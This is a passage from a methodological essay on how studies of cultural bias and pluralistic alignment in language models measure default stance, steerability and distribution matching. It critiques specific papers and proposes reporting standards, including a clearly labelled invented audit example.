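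*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) extended both halves to five open models and automated the search for a good prompt. One model proposes rewordings of the instruction, and the model under test answers the ten questions for many countries under each rewording. The software keeps the wording that brings the answers closest to those countries on average. The researchers optimised the instruction on 80% of the countries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every country had been in a test set. The table shows average distances, using the search method that did best overall.

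| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of…" | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The abstract presents the work as a way to make analyses reflect a target population's values "rather than default model priors". The experiment is good evidence that an optimised instruction can steer most of these models towards countries it was not tuned on. It does not test new questions, because the held-out countries answered the same ten. The instruction also leaves the models' default behaviour unchanged. Eren and colleagues warn that closeness on the map may not carry over to open-ended writing, dialogue or policy analysis.

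Tao and colleagues defend the country prompt as "simple, flexible, and accessible" compared with prompting in the local language or fine-tuning. Earlier studies had found that prompting in the local language did not work well, and it doesn't help someone who has to write in English at work. Fine-tuning can work but costs more than most people can afford. The defence holds for a user who knows about the default, is willing to name a country, and lives in one where naming it helps. It also holds to some extent beyond surveys, since Arif and colleagues found that naming the country improved written advice. It fails for the Finn, whose answers the prompt would have made worse, and neither the Finn nor the Jordanian could have known whether the prompt would help without seeing the survey results. The prompt also gives developers no reason to leave the default alone, because it helps only the people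 who use it.

### Trained on a survey, tested on spam

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) tries to change the model itself, using a low-cost method to build cultural differences into it. The abstract reports that the resulting models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5% on 60 culture-related datasets.

The training material came from 50 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, migration and security, with one answer per culture for each question. For example, on whether men make better political leaders than women, the answer was "disagree" for the culture labelled English, represented by the United States, and "strongly agree" for Arabic culture, represented by the average of Jordan and Iraq. The team used GPT-4 to help reword the questions and kept the answers the same. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 on the results for each of nine cultures,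 at about $6 per copy, and one more copy for all nine together.

Most of the evaluation tested classification rather than survey answers. The models had to classify 68,607 items in 59 test sets, for example by labelling messages as offensive, hateful, threatening or spam. In a smaller test, Gemini Pro compared answers to 65 open-ended questions and ranked the tuned models above GPT-3.5 for eight of the nine cultures.

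Some of these tasks depend on culture because people in different places take offence at different things. A model that agrees more often with the labellers of a set of Arabic messages may therefore have become better at judging as Arabic speakers would. This agreement is some evidence of steerability, but for hate speech it is weaker evidence than a comparison with a population's own answers, and for spam it is very weak. A model could also score highly on these tests and still answer new survey questions in ways that no Jordanian or Iraqi would recognise.

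Li and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 often discussed a message from several sides or responded that it couldn't judge without more context, while the tuned models usually gave a clear verdict. This may explain part of the gain, because giving clear verdicts more often can raise a model's score on a yes-or-no test whichever culture it has learned about. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and most tasks improved only after the team added the reworded versions. The rewordings contain no new information about any culture, so they may have taught the models to answer firmly, or helped them learn the original 50 answers through repetition. Training a copy on the wrong culture's answers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

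The team expects survey training to carry over because a theory from social psychology holds that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. Even if this is true of people, it is only a hypothesis about language models. Tao and colleagues caution about their own results that human answers to such surveys correlate with behaviour, but a model's may not. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the transfer. It argues that most synthetic training data imitate general cultural knowledge, which leaves a "task adaptation gap" when people use the models for practical tasks.

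Li and colleagues defend their choice of data by saying that cultural survey data are extremely rare and that the World Values Survey may be the most comprehensive source. This is a good reason to train on the survey and an even better reason to test on it. Durmus and colleagues took 353 questions from a single wave, so training on 50 leaves plenty for a test. The defence also doesn't justify keeping only one answer per culture, because the survey records how opinion divides within each country. A model trained to answer "strongly agree" for an entire culture learns to leave out everyone there who disagrees.

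### What 29 papers evaluated

Meng-Chen Wu and Umesh Bodhwani checked papers' labels against their experiments across much of the field in their October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gathered 70 works on pluralistic alignment or related topics that were public by 14 October. Their main table includes only the 29 that had one of the three kinds of pluralism as their objective and specified whose judgements defined success.

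Wu and Bodhwani classified these papers by what they evaluate, even where the title or the authors' terms suggest something else. A paper that puts a nationality in its prompts counts as steerable only if it tests whether the answers are faithful to that nationality. One that produces varied answers counts as distributional only if it compares how often each answer occurs with how often people give it. A paper can fit more than one category, so Wu and Bodhwani made 38 assignments for the 29 papers.

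| | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Counting papers instead of assignments better shows how often researchers test more than one target. Eight of the 29 papers have both a steerable and a distributional assignment. The other 21 have evidence for only one kind of pluralism: nine distributional, eight steerable and four Overton. So for most of these papers, a general claim to have made a model "more pluralistic" would go beyond the evidence.

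Of the 41 works left out, 16 had an objective or a perspective but specified no population. This is not a fault in all of them, because the group includes conceptual work such as the paper in which Sorensen and colleagues defined the three kinds of pluralism.

These numbers depend on one coder's judgement, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed. One of the 29 papers, *Demographic Pluralism*, also has Wu as its first author. The survey found papers through keywords and citations and is not presented as a census, so the low Overton count may partly reflect the search method. Only one classification is marked as borderline, and removing that paper lowers the Overton count from four to three and changes nothing else. The survey also doesn't count how many papers claim more than they tested, though its notes on individual papers include some examples.

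### The most common answer as the group's view

One example is DVMap, a training method Zhu, Ren and colleagues published in 2026. The paper's title describes "fine-grained pluralistic value alignment" through "high-consensus" links between demographic groups and values. According to Wu and Bodhwani, the method removes cases where members of a group substantially disagree, then tests whether the model predicts the preference of the groups that remain. They therefore count it as evidence of steerability but not of distribution matching.

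The filter greatly changes what a good score means. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions. On 40 of them, 90% of a group give the same answer, and on the other 60 only 55% do. A model that always gives the more common answer is right on every question, with or without the filter. Its total variation distance from the group is 0.10 on the 40 high-consensus questions and 0.45 on the rest, or 0.31 on average. A test restricted to the 40 questions would miss most of that error even if it measured distance. *Demographic Pluralism* found that divided questions are not rare in GlobalOpinionQA.

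*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, by Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a second case. The subtitle calls it a study of cultural alignment, but Wu and Bodhwani note that it tests whether the model reproduces each subgroup's most common values rather than the full spread of the subgroup's answers. The Extreme model in the two-country example would get a perfect score on that test.

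Averages can hide disagreement in the same way. The Inglehart-Welzel map shows each country as a single point. If half of a country's respondents rate abortion 1 on a ten-point scale and half rate it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that alternates between 5 and 6 matches that average exactly, although no respondent gave either answer and the total variation distance is 1. The distances that Tao and colleagues and Eren and colleagues report can therefore show that a model has moved towards a country's average position, but not whether its answers vary as people's do.

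There is a good reason to use the most common answer for small groups, which is that the spread of their answers can only be measured roughly. A survey may contain only 20 people of a given age, sex, education and religion. If 70% of such people say yes, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. But the most common answer is no more reliable when opinion is closely divided. If the true split is 55 to 45, a random sample of 20 will show the minority view ahead about a quarter of the time. Keeping only groups with high consensus avoids this problem, and it suits questions such as whether to open a present in front of the guest, where a user mainly needs to know what is usual. The result then supports a narrower claim, about the views that members of a group share rather than the group's values in general.

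### Variety as representation

The one borderline paper in Wu and Bodhwani's table is *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* by Yang, Wenger and So (2026). Its subtitle describes it as a framework for "distributional pluralism", but according to the survey's notes, it measures how much of the range of human responses a model covers and whether the model's responses stay within that range. Neither measure depends on how often people give each response, so Wu and Bodhwani classify the paper as a study of Overton pluralism.

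Suppose 90% of people give one answer and 5% give each of two others. A model that gives all three equally often covers every human answer and no others, yet its total variation distance from the population is 0.57. It would make each minority view look more than six times as common as it is. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of the opposite problem, in which a population splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose.

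The framework is still a clear improvement on counting different outputs, because a model gets no credit for responses that people don't give. Coverage is also a sensible goal for suggesting story ideas, where few users care whether the ideas appear in the right proportions. But the word "distributional" could mislead readers into thinking that the proportions are right.

The CuE study by Khanuja and colleagues uses "debiasing" with a similar double meaning. Its pooled outputs were more varied, but this was evidence of steering, not of a changed default. Measuring coverage or pooled variety would not reveal the flattening or caricature that Cultural Divergence Preservation measures.

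### One system with three separate tests

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, claim progress on all three kinds of pluralism, and they test each one separately. Their system pairs a large language model with six smaller ones, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from American news or social media. The smaller models, which the paper calls community models, first comment on the user's question. The large model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

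- In Overton mode, it summarises all the comments in one response.
- In steerable mode, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and bases its answer on that.
- In distributional mode, it computes a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the software averages them using weights such as each party's share of registered voters.

For the Overton mode, the researchers checked how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the response. Compared with the strongest alternative, coverage was 27.8% higher for Llama 2 13B and 50.3% higher for ChatGPT. Human judges and GPT-4 also found the responses more pluralistic. The table shows some results for the other two modes with base and post-trained versions of ChatGPT. Higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the last.

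| Test | Base, alone | Base, with community models | Post-trained, alone | Post-trained, with community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges a situation by a requested value (accuracy) | 43.9% | 50.7% | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| Gives a US group's most common answer (accuracy) | 39.1% | 47.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Matches a country's spread of answers (Jensen-Shannon distance) | 0.360 | 0.274 | 0.435 | 0.316 |

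The community models helped in every row, which supports the abstract's claim to advance each objective. But different versions are best for steering and for distribution matching. With the community models, the post-trained version is 9 percentage points better than the base version at giving a group's most common answer, but it matches the countries' distributions less closely. A single "pluralism score" averaged over these tests would have hidden that trade-off. Adding models trained on cultural texts from each continent improved the match with countries' answers but made the system worse at answering as American groups.

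The individual tests also have weaknesses. The test on American groups compares only the most common answer, though Feng and colleagues describe the result as greater faithfulness to personas. Suh and colleagues later compared the full distribution of answers for American groups and found that the method was farther from people's answers than a uniform guess. In a second distributional test, on moral dilemmas, Feng and colleagues assumed an even split between two actions for every ambiguous dilemma instead of taking the target from a survey, so a model that always gave the two actions equal probability would score perfectly on those dilemmas. In the country test, the gain was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%, as one would expect from community models trained mostly on American sources.

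Even so, a reader can tell which result belongs to which target, and later work has built on the separation. Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, used the system as a baseline for their own method and kept its three modes distinct.

### One name for several goals

A researcher might defend the shared name "pluralistic alignment", with some justification, by saying that it helped a young field get started. People who wanted to simulate surveys, personalise assistants or present several sides of an argument could find one another's work and share datasets. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, for example, are each used to test both steerability and distribution matching. Wu and Bodhwani themselves began their search with the phrase. By 2026 the field had workshops of its own and a shared task in which teams competed to align models with the values of particular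 countries.

The broad term "pluralistic alignment" is useful as a workshop name or a search term, but it is too imprecise for the sentence in an abstract that reports a result. Sorensen and colleagues divided the idea into three kinds in the same 2024 paper that set out the research programme, so anyone who has adopted the general term since then could have used a more precise one.

The shared name also did not cover the default stance, which is not one of the three kinds. Much of the research on it has been called "cultural bias" or "cultural alignment" instead, and Wu and Bodhwani's 70 works include neither the study by Tao and colleagues nor *CultureLLM*. A researcher who wants to say that a model no longer answers like a Westerner by default therefore has no standard term for the claim. The obvious substitutes are "less biased" and "better aligned", but other papers already use both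 for steerability.

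## What a study must measure to support each claim

Even a precisely worded claim depends on the model's answers, which can change with the layout of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured the size of this effect in five leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

### The same question in another format

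One study used 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied two details unrelated to the topic. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and the model replied with either an option's number or its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, about a third of the step from one option to the next. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so an apparent cultural difference of this size could come entirely from the format.

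A second test replaced survey questions with hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs, with one letter at each end of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. The five models then judged 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied four things: whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, whether they had to give reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether they judged as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Across the six dimensions, these four changes significantly affected the result in 14 of 24 cases. The largest effect was on long-term orientation, when the models had to give reasons.

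Some of this instability may be reasonable. The hiring manager's prompt mentioned "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could justify favouring a forward-looking applicant. The order of options and the length of scales also affect people's answers, and the study did not test people on the same variations. The study therefore shows that one format is not enough, but it does not show that models are less stable than people.

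Offering a neutral option can matter even more. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as the middle of a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Without that option, the model ranked the countries again.

A neutral answer may reflect indifference or trained caution. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models ranked highest in the abstract with the values they favoured in dilemmas. When the models could stay neutral on the abstract comparisons, their remaining preferences predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Forced choices therefore carry some information, but a study should also report how often the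 model stays neutral when it can.

### From some values to others

Khan and colleagues also asked whether a few cultural dimensions are enough to predict the rest. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered Hofstede's survey as a person from each of its countries. They then grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again using only some of them. The groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the six-dimension groupings little better than chance.

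The same was true of real countries' scores, so this is largely a property of Hofstede's dimensions rather than a defect of the models. Even so, a model that matches Japan on individualism may be far from Japan on every other dimension, so a paper that tested only one dimension should name it.

### Other countries as stand-ins

In the steering test, the models answered the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. A prompt with example answers, chosen by optimisation software, reduced this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, a researcher who wanted to know what Nigerians think would have learned more from people in another country than from a model prompted to answer as a Nigerian.

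The ratio probably exaggerates the failure. The first prompt instructed the model to convince readers that a typical person from the country had chosen the answer, which invites caricature. The measure also seems to compare a model's single answer with a national average. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 50% in another say yes. The national averages differ by 0.10, but a model that correctly gives the first country's majority answer is 0.40 from that country's average, which makes the ratio 4. The test therefore mixes a failure to steer with a failure to reproduce the spread of answers. It also lacks a comparison with the models' default answers, so it does not show whether naming the country helped.

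Using other countries as a baseline for models is still worth copying. If a prompted model's answers are farther from Nigerians' answers than Kenyans' answers are, using the model to represent Nigerians is hard to justify.

### Do newer models behave better?

The order of answer options still affects how models respond. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) altered questions in seven ways and measured how often a model gave its most common answer to each question. On opinion questions, consistency was 0.89 when they paraphrased the instruction but only 0.33 when they reordered the options. On factual questions, consistency was 0.49 when they reordered the options. They name the models only by family (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen), so it is unclear how recent the models are.

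Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, it changed its original answer under 25 of 29 other wordings. The changes were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Claude's noise exceeded the spread between models on only one of the ten questions, far less often than GPT-4o's, though the researchers could not fully measure Claude's random variation.

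The best evidence of stability comes from *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), which tested 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in four roles on 224 two-option dilemmas. The models chose the more secular or liberal option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. Their ranking changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, although models in the middle could move by 9 to 14 places.

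Some of that stability may be an artefact of the order of the options. The secular or liberal option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where the researchers could identify it automatically, and the main test never reversed the order. A model that consistently favoured second options would therefore consistently rank as liberal. The stability of current flagship models also remains uncertain, because neither this study nor Nguyen and Ahmad's repeats all of Khan and colleagues' tests, and the newest model in either is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

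### Evidence for a claim about the default

A study that claims to have changed a model's default stance must measure the model's answers to prompts that set no condition, both before and after the change. Using the same format both times is not enough, because the format can affect the direction of the measured change. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on varying mixtures of opinionated text and measured how far they agreed with survey statements. In most cases, reversing the answer options reversed the direction of the measured effect.

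A change in the model's preference for an answer's position could produce this result. Suppose training makes a model 10 points more likely to choose whichever answer is labelled 1. Agreement then appears to rise by 10 points if 1 means "agree" and to fall by 10 if 1 means "disagree". Averaging the two orders correctly shows no change of opinion. A study therefore needs to test at least both orders and several wordings, and to report the result for each as well as the average.

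The study also needs open-ended answers, which are closer to ordinary use. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) suggests that realistic tasks may also give more stable results. Across five wordings, models' scores varied by 9.3% of their average on a values questionnaire but by only 2.5% on decisions in scenarios. Results from scenarios can still be unstable, as they were in the hiring test.

Finally, authors who call the change an improvement have to say what the default should move towards.

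### Evidence for a claim about steerability

A steerability claim needs answers from the group itself. The study should report both Δ_g, the improvement over the default, and the distance that remains. It should also test several ways of making the request. Dang and colleagues found that longer, more explicit descriptions of a country's values sometimes left models' answers farther from those of its people than a basic prompt did. The language of the request can matter too. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, naming the country worked better in English than in Chinese.

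The choice of countries matters as much. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, naming the country helped most models overall, but their combined distance from Iran grew by 3.5%. Dang and colleagues found that prompts moved Llama away from India and Mexico. A test limited to Britain, Germany and Canada would probably miss these failures.

Questions on which groups agree can reveal stereotyping, because a faithful model should hardly change its answer when the prompt names a different group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* looked for false divisions, where the real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points but the simulated ones differed by at least 25. On the World Values Survey, these made up as many as 41% of cases for the worst model. In the American data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models'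 answers.

The same paper compared models with a table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the World Values Survey, the table correctly predicted 38.8% of individual answers and the best model 27.7%. A method that predicts answers less accurately than the table deserves little trust where researchers cannot check its predictions, which is where a model would be most useful.

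### Evidence for a claim about distribution matching

A study that claims distribution matching must report the share of every answer and how it measured those shares, since token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages can disagree. It must also report results for each subgroup the claim covers, because the total can be correct even when errors in different subgroups cancel out.

The human shares are themselves estimates. In the countries that *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* covers, the World Values Survey's samples range from 1,200 people in Czechia to 3,036 in China. If these were simple random samples, the standard error for an evenly split answer would be 1.4 percentage points in Czechia and 0.9 in China. For a subgroup of 60 people it would be 6.5 points, so a three-point improvement in the match with that subgroup could easily be noise.

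Simulated answers are so easy to generate that a large sample can look far more precise than it is. Ten thousand replies from a biased model give a small margin of error around a wrong estimate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) converts a model's error into the number of real respondents who would be equally informative. If that number is 50, the margin of error should be that of a survey of 50 people.

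A model can match the distribution of answers to each question separately and still simulate unrealistic people. Suppose half of a population says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that answers each question at random matches both 50–50 splits. But it produces all four combinations of answers equally often, including two that no real person gave, so its total variation distance from the population over the combinations is 0.50.

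A model can match a population's average answers without matching the correlations between them. With one way of prompting and sampling, Mistral's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries were. But the pattern of correlations between its answers was much farther from the American pattern than any two countries' patterns were from each other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) also argues for testing correlations alongside the spread of answers to each question. This test matters most to anyone who analyses simulated respondents as individuals.

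### The reporting standard

Meng-Chen Wu and Umesh Bodhwani propose a minimum reporting standard in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Every result should state:

- the objective the authors claim to have met;
- the people whose judgements define success, and how the survey sampled them;
- how the researchers collected those judgements and the possible answers;
- how they obtained the model's responses or probabilities;
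- the metric that tests the claim.

A study that draws conclusions about subgroups should report the number of people in each group and the uncertainty alongside the overall score. Wu and Bodhwani don't prescribe a metric or a way of averaging. Weighting each group by its size, weighting all groups equally and reporting the result for the worst-served group measure different things, so the choice should depend on the claim.

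The standard would catch many of the problems in published work, but it does not cover the default stance. It would if it also included what the prompt said about culture in each test and whether the method still has any effect when the user does not name a culture.

Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their test before running it, so that they can't pick the most flattering format afterwards, and ask others to try to overturn the result. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) responds to their findings by asking a model about two opposite answers separately and counting the model as stable only if it accepts exactly one. This is a good test of consistency, but a model can be consistently wrong about a country.

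### An audit of an invented method

Harbour is an invented training method, and the numbers in this example are also invented. Its developers have 200 yes-or-no questions and survey answers from ten countries, including the United States. To keep the arithmetic simple, every country splits 65% to 35% on every question, but the majority answer varies by country. On 100 of the questions, the American majority disagrees with the majority in most of the other nine countries. The developers test the model in six formats, using two option orders for each of three wordings, and also collect free-written answers.

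| Target | Measure | Before | After | Smallest and largest change in any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default stance | Questions out of 100 on which the model sides with the American majority | 78 | 55 | −17 to −28 |
| Default stance | The same, in free-written answers | 72 | 60 | −9 to −15 |
| Steerability | Favours the majority answer of the country in the prompt | 71% | 72% | −2 to +4 points |
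| Distribution matching | Total variation distance from the country in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.33 | +0.06 to +0.12 |

The default has become less American in every format. Steerability has not detectably changed, because the result is positive in some formats and negative in others. Distribution matching is worse because the model has become more confident. Before training, it gave its favoured answer a probability of 80%. The distance from the country's distribution was 0.15 when that answer was the majority's and 0.45 when it was not. The favoured answer was the majority's 71% of the time, so the average distance was 0.24. After training, the probability was 90%, the two distances were 0.25 and 0.55, and the average was 0.33. A model that always split its probability evenly would score 0.15, better than Harbour before or after training.

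The authors could write these sentences in their abstract:

- "When the prompt named no country, the trained model sided with the American majority on 55 of 100 questions where most other countries disagreed, down from 78."
- "The shift was smaller in free-written answers, from 72 to 60."
- "We found no clear change in how often the model gave the majority answer of a named country."
- "Its answers matched the spread of opinion in named countries less closely than before."

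The evidence would not support these:

- "Harbour reduces cultural bias." Readers could take this to cover answers for named countries, which got worse by one measure and no better by the other.
- "Harbour represents ten national cultures with 72% accuracy." The figure is correct, but it was 71% without Harbour, and it ignores the minority in every country.
- "Harbour improves steerability by up to four points." This picks the best of six formats.
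- "Harbour gives the model a culturally neutral default." The model still sides with the American majority on more than half of these questions, and the authors have not defined neutrality.

Averaging the three targets could hide the problem altogether. If the study scored the default as the share of questions on which the model doesn't side with Americans, and distribution matching as 1 minus the distance, the average would rise from 0.56 to 0.61. That rise would appear to support the claim "Harbour improves overall pluralism", even though one target got worse.

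### What testing costs

The multiple-choice part of this audit needs 26,400 prompts: 200 questions, 11 conditions (ten countries and one with no country specified), six formats and two versions of the model. That is manageable if the provider returns token probabilities. If researchers have to sample 100 replies to each prompt instead, they need 2.64 million replies.

The number of replies a study needs per question depends on the claim. With one reply to each of 400 questions, the standard error of a model's average lean is at most 2.5 percentage points. Distribution matching takes more replies because it needs a reliable percentage for each question. With ten replies per question, even a model that exactly matched an evenly divided public would appear to be off by 12 percentage points on average. With 100 replies, it would still appear to be off by 4 points.

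Researchers can also save money by varying the format of a question instead of repeating it unchanged. Didenko and colleagues put each dilemma to most of their models 30 times at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives the same reply. The thousands of replies from a typical model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. Reversing the order of the options in half of those runs would have cost nothing extra and would have tested whether models prefer the option listed second.

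It is harder to manage with less human data, and a strict standard could discourage work on communities that no large survey covers. But a small survey is often enough to expose a large error. Answers from 100 randomly chosen people will clearly show if a model is off by 30 percentage points.

A study may reasonably test a single target if its title and abstract name that target. Someone building a tool for pollsters, for example, needs distribution matching but doesn't need to know how the model answers when the prompt names no country. A method that changes the model's answers only on request, such as a country prompt, needs no new test of default behaviour.

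Retraining can damage a target it was not meant to change, as Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training damaged steerability. Anyone who releases a retrained model for general use should therefore check default behaviour, steerability and distribution matching, even if two of the checks are small. Fifty questions, asked in both option orders and with and without a few country names in the prompt, would be too few to support a claim of improvement but enough to reveal a collapse.
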